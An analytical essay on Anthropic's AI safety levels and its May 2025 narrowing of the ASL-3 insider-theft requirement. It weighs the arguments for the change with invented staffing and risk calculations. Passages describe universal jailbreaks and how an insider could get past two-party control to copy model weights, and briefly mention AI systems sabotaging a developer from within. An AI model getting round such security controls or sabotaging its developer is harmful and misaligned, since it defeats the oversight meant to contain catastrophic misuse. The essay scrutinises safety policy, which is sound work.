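# Redefining what an AI safety level requires while keeping its name

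## What a named AI safety level is and what its name stands for

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will judge and limit the catastrophic risks of its most capable models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an early one in September 2023, called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have also published frameworks. Anthropic (2026) described the RSP as voluntary when it announced the third version. The catastrophic risks that Anthropic (2023) had in mind in version 1.0 were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model, that would not have happened without it.

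The core of the framework is a conditional promise that if a model reaches a stated level of ability (the capability threshold), stated protections (the required safeguards) must be in place. In a typical example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, the threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. A model with that ability needs stronger protection against both misuse and theft.

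The if-then form means people don't have to agree on when models will become dangerous. The developer has to test for the ability and have the protections ready in time. Under version 2.2, the protections could be required even without a positive test, because Anthropic had to act as though a model had passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was comfortably below it.

### The levels as Anthropic set them out in 2023

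Anthropic sorted its protections into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-1 required nothing and was for systems that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous ability, such as one that can supply information about bioweapons that a search engine would not turn up, but too unreliably to be useful in practice. Anthropic put its own Claude 2 at ASL-2 and thought the other leading models of the day probably belonged there too.

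ASL-3 applied to a model that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed a low-level ability to act autonomously. It added further protections to those of ASL-2. The levels above ASL-3 were mostly undefined. Anthropic offered some guesses about ASL-4 and promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

Anthropic described its AI safety levels (ASLs) as loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous biological materials. A biosafety level's number is shorthand for a set of precautions, and Anthropic wrote in a footnote that "ASL-N" should primarily work the same way. The footnote also allowed a looser usage, in which people call a model "an ASL-3 model" if its abilities merit ASL-3 precautions.

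The analogy to biosafety fails at the highest levels. The highest biosafety levels cover particular pathogens that already exist. Anthropic was writing precautions for models it had not yet seen, since in 2023 nobody had built one that would call for ASL-4 or, as far as Anthropic could tell, even ASL-3.

### Deployment, security and the theft of weights

Each level has two parts. Anthropic called them deployment measures and containment measures in 2023, and the Deployment Standard and the Security Standard by version 2.2. The Deployment Standard covers misuse of a model through the developer's own products. To meet it at ASL-3, Anthropic had to build several layers of defence, have testers try to break them (red-teaming), and find and fix successful jailbreaks quickly. The Security Standard covers theft, especially of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

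Weights matter so much because anyone who copies them has the model. A thief can run it on other machines, beyond the developer's filters, monitoring and account bans. The developer can't recall the stolen copy, although it can patch a jailbreak in the model it still runs. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests offers little protection either. Anthropic judged in 2023 that a thief could almost certainly undo that training for less than 1% of what the model had cost to train. It therefore based ASL-3 on what a model knows and can do, whether or not safety training makes it refuse. It saw a significant risk of catastrophe if a malicious or careless actor stole and ran an ASL-3 model, and a smaller risk that later improvements would let the model survive and spread by itself.

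In version 2.2, a model able to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic needed the ASL-3 Security Standard but not the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. Anthropic also had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of such a model pursuing goals of its own. So even within a single version, an outsider cannot tell from "ASL-3" alone which protections a model has.

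### Six parts that can change under one name

The name stands for several pages of text, and a developer can edit any of them without changing the name. The table below splits a level into six parts. The middle column summarises ASL-3 in version 2.2, using the security standard for the middle rows, and the right column lists invented changes.

| Part of the level | ASL-3 in version 2.2 | Invented change, same name |
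|---|---|---|
| What the term refers to | A set of protections, in two standards | "ASL-3" comes to mean the security standard alone |
| Trigger | Among others, significant help towards a weapon for people with basic training and up to a year to spend | The year becomes three months, so fewer models qualify |
| Adversaries covered | Criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, untargeted state hacking, employees with no route to the systems that process weights | Corporate spies come off the list |
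| Strength of protection | "Highly protected" against those adversaries | "Highly" becomes "reasonably" |
| Evidence demanded | A threat model, plans for audits and expert testing, and a report for the chief executive and a designated officer to approve | An outside auditor must sign the report as well |
| Consequence of falling short | Interim measures that give equal assurance; failing those, withdrawal of the model or deletion of its weights | The duty to delete becomes a duty to inform the board |

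Each of these changes is a redefinition, which means it changes what a named level requires, what it covers or what triggers it, but keeps the name. The auditor's signature would make the level harder to meet, so a redefinition does not always weaken a level.

A requirement such as "highly protected" is only as demanding as the list of attackers it covers, though a reader judging how strict a security standard is will probably look first at the strength of protection. Anthropic's list in version 2.2, from May 2025, leaves out state programmes that target the company specifically, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. The exclusion of those insiders was new in that version. A developer that shortens the list has less to build, even if it keeps the phrase "highly protected" word for word.

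A change to the trigger is also easy to miss, because raising it leaves the listed safeguards unchanged while more models go without them. A trigger that depends on the state of the world can shift without any edit. Anthropic noted in 2023 that a model which at first merited ASL-3 might later drop to ASL-2 because defences had improved or dangerous information had become more widely available. Other companies' equally dangerous models would not count as part of the background, so their existence would not lower a model's level.

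A safety level also depends on the evidence needed to show that a developer has met it, and on who judges that evidence. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic expected its security audits to include independent validation and outside red-teamers, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, had the final say on whether the company had met the standard. Two developers could use identical wording about attackers and the strength of protection and still differ a great deal in practice if one accepts less evidence.

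A safety level would only describe good practice if missing it had no consequence for the developer beyond embarrassment. In version 1.0 Anthropic promised to pause training if a model was close to the next level and the containment measures for that level were not ready. Version 2.2 also had a pause, which applied to training any model at least as capable as one whose weights Anthropic could not yet secure to the ASL-3 standard.

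### Renaming, reinterpretation and breach

Redefinition has three neighbours, and people run them together.

When "Security Standard" replaced "containment measures", anyone who knew the old term could see that something had changed and look up what it was. Redefining a level while keeping its name doesn't alert readers in this way.

Reinterpretation changes how the developer reads the label and text without changing either. Some of this is unavoidable. A footnote in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy said that where the text was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive and try to clarify the wording in the next update. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, still has the officer make judgement calls on interpretation. Even clear wording requires judgement, and people can disagree about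 whether a model has crossed a threshold whose wording has not changed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

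A breach is a failure to do what the text requires. Anthropic's (2026) record of its policy's history includes an example from October 2024, when the company reviewed its first year under the RSP. It had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. The same review includes a case closer to reinterpretation. Version 1.0 listed placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could act autonomously, and Anthropic had replaced them with others. One could read the policy as requiring a formal update before such a change, and Anthropic had not made one. It listed both episodes among the instances where it "fell short of meeting the full letter" of the policy, and judged that all of them posed minimal risk.

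Anthropic's next change shows how these categories overlap. In the new version, it lengthened the interval from three months to six, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed testing. Evaluations that were three days late under the old text would have been almost three months early under the new one. The explanation may well be right, since hurried evaluations can miss things. But a redefinition can make what would have been a future breach count as compliance, and it matters a good deal whether the developer makes the change before or after it has to meet the requirement. The May 2025 change to ASL-3 took effect eight days before Anthropic first activated that level.

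It can also be hard to tell a clarification from a redefinition. In April 2026 Anthropic reworded a threshold about AI doubling the pace of progress, because readers had pointed out that the phrase could mean doubling either progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic said it had always meant capabilities. The threshold therefore changed only for readers who had taken it to mean productivity, since doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress in capabilities.

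### Why keep the name and change the content

A level's name is worth keeping, partly because staff, directors and business partners need a short way to refer to a long list of duties. In 2023, for example, Anthropic committed to checking that its contracts with the companies distributing its models were compatible with the ASL system. By version 2.2 it also hoped that other developers would adopt similar frameworks and that regulators might learn from its own, which is easier if the terms don't change. It promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, and such a notice is useful only if both sides know what ASL-2 is. A fixed name also allows comparison over time. In version 3.4 Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on its "ASL-3 protections", which makes sense only if the term has some settled meaning to measure against.

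There are also good reasons to revise what a level requires. Anthropic admitted at the outset that its scheme involved "building the airplane while flying it", because it would have to act on some provisions before anyone could reasonably specify others. It told readers to expect corrections to existing levels as well as new levels, and thought most corrections would be small. If a developer could never revise ASL-3 after 2023, it would have to keep its first guess at the requirements, even though attack methods and defences change and a test that looked demanding one year may be useless the next.

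Anthropic also named circumstances in which it might deliberately loosen the rules. In 2023 it said it could imagine doing so in an extreme emergency, if a reckless actor such as a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI would help in the defence. Version 2.2 described a more ordinary case, in which a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, reasoning that its models would add little to the existing danger, and it promised to acknowledge the overall risk openly if it did.

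A developer may also have a less respectable motive for changing a standard, which is that the standard is hard to meet and the model is ready. Anthropic has acknowledged this temptation in a related document, the roadmap of safety goals it introduced in 2026. In version 3.4, it says it will strive not to make those goals less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them. Outsiders can struggle to tell a standard that was lowered for that reason from one that was corrected after the developer learned something, because in both cases the version number goes up and ASL-3 is still called ASL-3.

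## What Anthropic changed in ASL-3 in May 2025

Anthropic made the change in footnote 11 of its policy. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees" in section 4.2, which lists the attackers Anthropic must be "highly protected" against at ASL-3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) reworded the footnote when it replaced Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) on 14 May. Version 2.1 had taken effect on 31 March. The rest of section 4.2 is the same in both versions.

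### The footnote before and after

| Part of footnote 11 | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic promises | "robust insider risk controls to mitigate most insider risk" | "robust controls to mitigate basic insider risk" |
| Who is out of scope | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Basic insider | No such term | An insider with neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights |
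| Sophisticated insider | No definition | An insider who has persistent access to those systems or can request time-limited access |
| Further work | More protection as part of preparing for ASL-4 | More protection as part of preparing for "higher security levels" |

Anthropic didn't define "most insider risk", which could mean most of the people inside the company or most of the chance that one of them steals the weights. But the promise covered insider risk as a whole, so Anthropic could not keep it while ignoring the people who posed most of that risk. "Basic insider risk" is the risk from one group of people, who might pose nearly all of the total risk or a small part of it, depending on who is in the group.

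Under version 2.1, an insider fell outside ASL-3 only if they were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. Version 2.2 drops "highly" and inserts "or", so either condition is enough. For example, the new exclusion covers an engineer with access to the weights who copies them to sell to a criminal gang. The old one did not, because no state is involved. The new exclusion also covers an accountant with no special skill whom a foreign intelligence service is blackmailing. The change probably matters more for insiders with no state behind them, because the main text of both versions already excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, and gave compromising insiders as an example of how they might do it.

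The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because it suggests skill. Anthropic classified insiders as basic or sophisticated by their access, regardless of skill, so a new recruit who knows little about computer security is a sophisticated insider if the job includes access to the relevant machines.

The two definitions also overlap if read literally. An employee who can request access but doesn't currently have any is a basic insider because she has no access, and a sophisticated insider because she can request it. Anthropic would then have promised to mitigate the risk from her and declared it out of scope in the same sentence. It is more sensible to read the exclusion as covering her, because otherwise employees would move in and out of the standard's scope each time a temporary permission began or expired.

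Anthropic did not define "systems that process model weights". The phrase could mean a few machines on which staff can open the raw files, or every server that loads a model to train it, test it or answer a customer. Under the broader reading, a large part of an AI company's technical staff might have access.

The change in the last row of the table matters less, but it did remove a milestone. Under the old wording, once Anthropic reached ASL-4, an outsider could have asked whether protection against insiders had improved as promised. The new wording, "higher security levels", doesn't specify a point at which to ask.

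### What the main text still tells a reader

The list in section 4.2 of attackers ASL-3 protects against includes "internal employees". The next paragraph, on who is out of scope, doesn't mention ordinary insiders. In the executive summary, Anthropic describes the standard as high protection against "non-state attackers attempting to steal model weights", and the table of capability thresholds has a similar description. An employee who steals the weights for money is a non-state attacker. None of these passages changed between March and May.

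A reader could notice the difference only by checking the footnote, the changelog (Anthropic's list of changes between versions, printed at the back of the policy), or the redline (a copy of the policy with every textual change marked).

The old exception was in the same footnote, so Anthropic did not make it harder to find. But the old exception was narrow enough that a reader who skipped the footnote would still get a roughly correct idea of the standard from the phrase "internal employees". With the new exception, that reader could be wrong about whether the standard covers a large part of the staff.

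The policy still covered employees with access to the weights. Anthropic built its ASL-3 measures on the ASL-2 Security Standard, which includes an insider risk programme that ties access to job roles and exempts no one.

### From the new footnote to the first ASL-3 model

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it judged that the model did not need ASL-3 protections. But it saw some improvement on test tasks related to biological weapons and expected later models to come close to the threshold. After the release, it decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next frontier model, even if it had not yet established that the model needed them.

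Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May. On 22 May, Anthropic announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025) that it was releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. It had deployed every earlier model under ASL-2, so it never released a model under ASL-3 while the old footnote was in force.

The eight-day gap suggests but does not establish that Anthropic would have failed the old standard. One reason is that Anthropic published the month of its activation report and the day of its announcement, but not the date on which it concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. Claude Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on some of the weapons-related tests, and some of the outside experts who tested it had told Anthropic that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. Anthropic described the activation as a precaution and was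 still determining whether the model needed it, but under its policy, being unable to rule out that need was enough to make the protections mandatory. If Anthropic reached that conclusion before 14 May, it had to provide the old level of insider protection, or an equivalent stopgap, for at least a few days. If it did so later, the old footnote never bound it in practice.

Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. Anthropic must publish the new text before it takes effect and record the differences in the changelog. If the company followed this procedure, the board approved the rewording of footnote 11.

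### What Anthropic had planned and what it built

In October 2024, Anthropic published what it called non-binding descriptions of its future ASL-3 safeguards, several of which addressed insider risk. The company planned to divide its systems into compartments, partly to reduce that risk, and to set up a programme encouraging staff to report it. Researchers would get tools that let them work without direct access to the weights. Anthropic also planned to replace persistent, high-privilege access to the weights with temporary permission, which would require a hardware key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval. Outside testers would simulate attacks by insiders, and fake model weights would serve as bait for intruders. The plans did not distinguish between basic and sophisticated insiders.

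Anthropic had put a good deal of this in place by May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the longer report that accompanied the announcement, it had added more than 100 new security controls. It picked out four of them:

- Limits on how fast data can leave the environments where the weights are kept. The weights are very large files, so a low enough limit makes copying them slow and easier to notice. Anthropic called this control preliminary and hoped to tighten it until a thief could hardly finish before someone detected the transfer.
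- Two-party control. Any employee who needs access to the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, justify the request and get a second person to authorise it. The permission then expires on its own.
- A list of approved software for staff computers, which blocks programs that are not on it.
- Stricter review of changes to sensitive code.

Anthropic also reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, just inside the 5–10% it expected the standard to require.

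Anthropic still had defences against its most trusted staff, whom the new footnote excludes. Two-party control applies to exactly these people, and the limits on outgoing data slow down a thief with a valid login as much as one without.

The redefinition removed the duty to show that those defences were good enough. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic has to write a Safeguards Report that makes the case for its protections against the groups in scope. For example, an engineer with a legitimate reason to work on a system that holds weights could get a colleague's routine approval and then copy the files. To make a complete case under version 2.1, Anthropic would have had to address this engineer or explain why it had covered "most insider risk" without doing so, but under version 2.2 it can leave her out.

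The activation report states the new boundary openly. It lists "basic insiders" among the attackers in scope and puts sophisticated and state-compromised insiders out of scope, along with nation-states and hacking groups of similar ability. An appendix reprints section 4.2 with the new footnote. In the shorter announcement, Anthropic gave the same boundary in a footnote and promised to keep improving its "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats". But the activation report presents the boundary as what the policy requires without mentioning that it was eight days old, so a reader new to ASL-3 on 22 May would have had no reason to suspect that it had recently changed.

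### How Anthropic disclosed the change

In the 14 May 2025 entry on its public page of policy updates, Anthropic called version 2.2 "a minor revision" that amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. Anthropic said the previous text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders, and referred readers to the changelog. The page links to a redline for version 2.2 but not for version 2.1.

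In the changelog, Anthropic described the change in nearly the same words and gave its reasons, which were essentially that the dangers ASL-3 is meant to contain depend little on insiders stealing weights. This was better disclosure than a new version number alone, because anyone who read either entry would have known that the standard had narrowed and roughly where.

They would not have known by how much, because neither entry defines a sophisticated insider. Without the definition, most readers would probably imagine a few unusually capable saboteurs and accept the word "minor". The entries also don't mention that "most insider risk" had become "basic insider risk". Readers had to check the footnote or the redline to learn that the distinction was now between people with a route to the weights and people without one.

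### How many employees the exclusion covers

Whether the revision was minor depends partly on how many people it excludes. In a hypothetical company with 1,000 employees, *h* have access to systems that process model weights, and another *r* don't have access but can request it. The exclusion covers *h* + *r* people, so the company must still protect itself against the other 1,000 − *h* − *r*.

| Arrangement at the invented company | Hold access (*h*) | Can only request it (*r*) | Excluded | Staff still covered |
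|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small team handles the weights | 10 | 20 | 30 | 97% |
| Many research engineers are eligible | 50 | 150 | 200 | 80% |
| All technical staff are eligible | 100 | 500 | 600 | 40% |
| Anyone with a reason may ask | 10 | 990 | 1,000 | 0% |

The wording of footnote 11 fits every row. Anthropic can hardly have meant the last one, since defining a basic insider would be pointless if nobody was one. Still, two-party control is open to "any employee needing access", and the footnote doesn't set how likely a request must be to succeed before someone counts as able to make it.

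In every row, most of the excluded people are excluded only because they can ask for access. If the company cuts the number of people with persistent access from 200 to 10 and makes the other 190 ask each time, an attacker who steals one of those 190 logins no longer gets straight to the weights. Security has improved, but the number of excluded employees is still 200.

The share of staff covered can also overstate the share of risk covered, because the excluded employees are the ones best placed to steal the weights. Suppose each of them is 50 times as likely to steal the weights as a colleague with no access. In the first row, the 30 excluded employees then count for 30 × 50 = 1,500, against 970 for everyone else, so they account for about 61% of the insider risk. In the second row, they account for about 93%. The factor of 50 is invented, like the company, and with a factor of 5 the figures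 would be about 13% and 56%. A company could therefore truthfully report that its standard covered 97% of its staff whether the standard left out most of the insider risk or only a little of it.

Anthropic has only hinted at its own numbers, referring in the changelog to "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". That sounds more like the first row than the third, but the footnote's test is whether someone can request access, which is different from being capable of theft.

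### Whether people outside the company count as insiders

The example so far assumes that an insider is an employee, which seems the natural reading of a footnote attached to the words "internal employees". In November 2025 it became clear that at least some people at Anthropic read the footnote more broadly.

Claude runs in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and section 4.2 of Anthropic's policy has corporate espionage teams in scope. Habryka (2025) argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that such a team at one of these companies, with an executive's backing, could physically access the machines and extract the weights, so Anthropic was probably in breach of its policy. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made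 no exceptions. By Habryka's account, Clinton also said that the May update dealt with the concern. Another Anthropic employee wrote that the update had put this kind of attack out of scope.

That answer works only if some people at the cloud companies are insiders. Habryka thought this badly stretched the meaning of "insider", and estimated that it would bring the number of sophisticated insiders to between 2,000 and 3,000. He and others he had asked had assumed 50 to 100 when they read the policy. Both figures are guesses by people outside Anthropic. The Anthropic employee disputed the higher estimate, doubting that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. The employee expected that sophisticated insiders at Anthropic outnumbered those elsewhere, but gave no figure for either group. If that is right, counting insiders at other companies would less than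 double the excluded group, so the invented company with 200 excluded employees would exclude fewer than 400 people in all.

Later in the exchange the employee explained that they had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and that they had asked around but could not find out why the footnote was worded differently. The difference matters for someone like a data-centre technician, who can reach the machines but has no permission to read what is on them. On the employee's reading, Anthropic must still be highly protected against the technician, whereas the literal wording may well exclude the technician from that requirement, provided that people at partner companies count as insiders at all. So six months after the change, an Anthropic employee publicly defending the footnote did not read it literally. The employee said they would push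 for a clarification or revision in the next version of the policy.

### Whether Anthropic has since published the number

As of December 2026, the number of people who hold or can request access does not appear to be public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first in a series begun in February under the third version of the policy, covers the company's safeguards as well as its models and has an appendix on the security of model weights. Its summary includes controls against weight theft among the ASL-3 protections but doesn't give the number of people who can access the weights. Neither do the notes on Anthropic's updates page through August 2026. Since July 2026, the policy has required public Risk Reports to indicate where Anthropic has removed material, so readers should at least be able to tell that something is missing.

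Anthropic may have a good reason not to publish the exact number, which could help an attacker decide whom to bribe or threaten. A rough range, such as "under 5% of staff", would reveal much less and still distinguish the first row of the table from the others.

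## Whether the insider change was a weakening and whether it was justified

The May 2025 change raises three questions that people often treat as one: whether the new requirement is weaker than the old one, whether it is still strong enough for the models it covers, and whether Anthropic changed it at a proper time. The answers can differ, because a company can weaken an excessive standard and still leave it adequate, or have good reasons for a change but make it at a suspiciously convenient time.

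### A test for weakening

A security arrangement is everything a company does to protect its model weights, together with the facts that determine how well this works, such as how many people have access. Each version of the policy defines a set of arrangements that satisfy a given level. We can compare two versions by checking whether one set contains the other.

- If C(old) is a proper subset of C(new), the change is a weakening. Everything that used to pass still passes, and so does something that used to fail.
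- If C(new) is a proper subset of C(old), the change is a strengthening.
- If neither set contains the other, the change is mixed.
- If the sets are equal, only the wording has changed.

For example, a rule that requires a locked door and a guard becomes weaker if it drops the guard. If it drops the guard and adds a camera, the change is mixed, because a building with a guard and no camera used to pass and now fails. The test shows the direction of a change, but not its size or motive.

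In version 2.1, Anthropic promised to mitigate "most insider risk". In version 2.2, it promised to mitigate only the risk from insiders who neither have nor can request access to systems that process the weights. The table applies both versions to four invented arrangements. "Staff with access" includes those who can request it.

| Invented arrangement | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong controls on everyone | Passes | Passes |
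| Strong controls on staff without access; staff with access could steal the weights, and pose 93% of the insider risk | Fails | Passes |
| The same controls, but staff with access pose only 13% of the insider risk | Arguably passes | Passes |
| Strong controls on staff with access, who pose 93% of the insider risk; weak controls on everyone else | Fails in practice | Fails |

The company in the second row fails the old text and passes the new one, so the change weakened the standard unless some other arrangement passes the old text and fails the new one. The company in the last row does so if judged by the footnotes alone. It satisfies the old footnote because it has dealt with 93% of the insider risk, and it fails the new one because it neglects the only insiders still in scope. But both versions also demand high protection against criminal gangs, and if an accountant without access can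 get to the weights, a gang that steals the accountant's password probably can too. So the company fails both versions. Apart from contrived cases, such as a weakness that only somebody inside the building could exploit, Anthropic weakened the standard.

How much the change weakened the requirements depends on numbers that Anthropic hasn't published. If staff with access pose a small share of the company's insider risk, as in the third row, it may already have been free to leave them out, in which case the change made little difference to what it had to build.

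### Whether the new footnote only made the old one precise

A defender of the change could reply that "most insider risk" was too vague for anyone to say who failed to meet it, and that Anthropic only made the requirement more precise. A vague requirement has several reasonable readings, each with its own C(old). If one of these equals C(new), the developer can claim that it chose a reading and did not weaken the requirement. The old phrase does have such a reading, since it could mean the risk from most of the people in the company, which would always have allowed Anthropic to leave out a small group with access.

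That reading is hard to accept because the old footnote made an exception only for highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders. Someone who writes such a narrow exception normally intends the rule to cover insiders just outside it.

Anthropic's description of the change doesn't fit the reply well either. Its changelog says that version 2.2 "excludes" both kinds of insider, whereas the entry for version 2.0 says "clarified" for an earlier revision to the list of attackers in scope. Anthropic also argued that the dangers at this level did not warrant protection against these insiders, which it would not have needed to argue if the standard had never required that protection. The old text therefore sets a higher standard than the new one on every reading except the most lenient, under which the two are the same.

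The new text is not very precise. The phrase "systems that process model weights" puzzled even an Anthropic employee who defended the footnote in November 2025. Anthropic used the phrase again to define sophisticated insiders in its February 2026 Risk Report.

### Jailbreaks and theft as routes to a weapon

In the changelog, Anthropic briefly argued that the weaker standard is enough, addressing the two thresholds that require ASL-3 security separately. For the weapons threshold, it argued that the danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably gets past a model's defences, than through theft. It added that the employees who might be able to steal the model are too few to affect the risk much.

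Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised the change the day after Anthropic activated ASL-3. He accepted that the new standard was defensible for weapons, and was much more worried about its use for models that automate AI research. But he thought Anthropic had overlooked the harm that could follow from a theft by someone with no interest in weapons. As models become more valuable, people have more reason to steal them for money or advantage. Copies may then spread until one reaches somebody dangerous, and by then people may also have learned to get more out of the model.

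A rough calculation suggests that Anthropic's comparison was reasonable in 2025. Let *j* be the fraction of the year in which a good universal jailbreak is publicly available, *q* the yearly chance that someone steals the weights and they leak to the public, and *T* the number of years for which the leaked model remains useful to an attacker. If equally many people would exploit either route, theft adds as much unguarded access as jailbreaks do when

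*q* × *T* = *j*.

Anthropic had estimated that such jailbreaks would be available on 10–20% of days or fewer. If *T* is one year, the chance of a leak would have to reach 10–20% a year before theft contributed as much as jailbreaks, which seems high for a company with a serious security programme. The calculation leaves out that a stolen model takes up terabytes and needs expensive machines to run, which reduces the risk from theft by limiting who can use it. It also leaves out that jailbreaks often make a model less capable, whereas a stolen copy works at full strength, which makes theft more dangerous by comparison.

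The comparison gets worse for Anthropic as its defences against jailbreaks improve. As of February 2026, it knew of no public universal jailbreak since it upgraded its filters in May 2025. If *j* is one day in a hundred, a 1% yearly chance of a leak is enough for theft to matter as much as jailbreaks. Total risk is lower in that case, but theft makes up more of it. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog's summary of the company's second Risk Report, Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it closes other ways of using its models without safeguards.

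The changelog also doesn't fully address a concern in Anthropic's activation report, which is that stolen weights could give an attacker "persistent and unfettered access" and so allow the long series of harmful exchanges at the centre of Anthropic's threat model. This concern is compatible with the claim that jailbreaks are more likely than theft. But the changelog considers only likelihood and the number of possible thieves, which leaves out much of the case for protecting weights, because a theft can be severe even if it is rare, and a stolen copy can't be recalled.

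Not every theft would lead to a leak, though. In the November 2025 exchange about cloud providers, Habryka estimated a roughly 6% chance that Google, Amazon or Microsoft would think it worth trying to steal a competitor's weights within a year. A company that succeeded would have strong reason to keep the copy secret, so the theft would hurt Anthropic but do little to help a would-be terrorist.

### Whether a few employees can matter

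The comparison with jailbreaks cannot justify the change by itself, because it applies to every thief. If theft is a minor route to a weapon, it is also minor when the thief is a criminal gang or a corporate spy, and Anthropic kept both in scope. The case for treating insiders with access differently therefore depends on the claim about the small number of employees.

A small group can still pose most of the insider risk, so the claim holds only if each member is also unlikely to try to steal weights. The Anthropic employee in the November 2025 exchange gave some support for this, arguing that the company has its own commercial reasons to keep the group small and vet its members, so a safety policy that required more would bring little extra benefit. That is plausible, but neither side had data on how often AI company staff try to steal weights.

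Greenblatt objected that outside criminals commonly get in by hacking an insider and using that person's access. If Anthropic could not stop its own engineers from stealing the weights, he doubted that it could be "highly protected" against a gang that controlled an engineer's account. This is a strong point about security, but it also implies that the weakening may be small. The standard still covers organised criminals, so Anthropic still has to make a hijacked account nearly useless to them. If that takes most of the controls that would stop a dishonest engineer, the new standard requires most of what the old one did.

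Two-party control is still less effective against a dishonest engineer than against a stranger with a stolen password. The engineer can invent a convincing reason for a request, talk a colleague into approving it and work from an approved laptop, and may know which behaviour sets off an alarm. How far Anthropic weakened ASL-3 therefore depends partly on how strictly it interprets its duty to stop criminals who have taken over an insider's account.

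Greenblatt also pointed out that the change makes it harder for staff to object that Anthropic is failing its own policy, regardless of how many people could steal the weights. Staff who understand security can judge a company's defences by asking how they would steal the weights. An engineer who saw an easy way to do it had evidence of a possible breach of the policy under the old standard, but under the new one she may have found only a weakness that Anthropic has declared out of scope.

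The employee's defence goes further than the changelog. At this level of ability, the employee was mainly worried about individuals and small groups of terrorists, and thought that keeping out "most opportunistic attackers" was enough to contain the threat. Version 2.2 uses nearly the same phrase for the lower standard, ASL-2, which calls for security that "can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers". If the employee is right, ASL-3 security was stricter than the weapons threshold needed, both before and after the change. Anthropic's later advice is consistent with this view. For this kind of weapons risk, the industry-wide recommendations in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) include precautions against opportunistic theft, and they call for much stronger security only at higher thresholds.

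The new standard was probably adequate for weapons in May 2025. The argument for it is incomplete because it includes little about leaks and no figures, but even its main critic was somewhat sympathetic to the conclusion.

### Models that automate research

Anthropic's other argument concerns AI R&D-4, its name for an AI's ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic wrote in the changelog that the dangers of this capability generally don't depend on theft, and come from AI systems that sabotage the company from within.

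But the ASL-3 Security Standard, which applied at this threshold, is meant to prevent theft, and Anthropic dealt with sabotage through a separate requirement, the written case about models pursuing goals of their own. If theft hardly matters at this threshold, it is unclear why Anthropic required the security standard there, and if theft does matter, Anthropic needed to explain in the changelog why theft by insiders doesn't.

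Greenblatt thought theft mattered a lot. A model past this threshold works fast and is far better than a person at some tasks, so it could speed up AI research for whoever has it. He guessed that research might go about one and a half times as fast. A thief with a rival laboratory could use the model this way without publishing anything, so this risk remains even if stolen models rarely reach terrorists.

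He also objected that ASL-3 has to be adequate for every model between its own threshold and the next one. For AI research, the next threshold in version 2.2 was a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. Anthropic defined this using effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. A model would cross the threshold if two years of such growth happened in one, an increase of 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold. If AI packed a year and a half of progress into one year, the increase would be 35 to the power of 1.5, or about 200-fold. That would be an extraordinary acceleration, but it would still fall below the threshold at which Anthropic had to protect the weights to a higher standard than ASL-3.

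Greenblatt somewhat overstated how capable a model could become while staying at ASL-3. To keep a model there, Anthropic had to show that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold, and otherwise treat it as having crossed. This narrows the range of models that ASL-3 covers, but only if tests can detect how close a model is to the threshold. Greenblatt worried that measurements would lag behind the models. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, the threshold below this one, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like.

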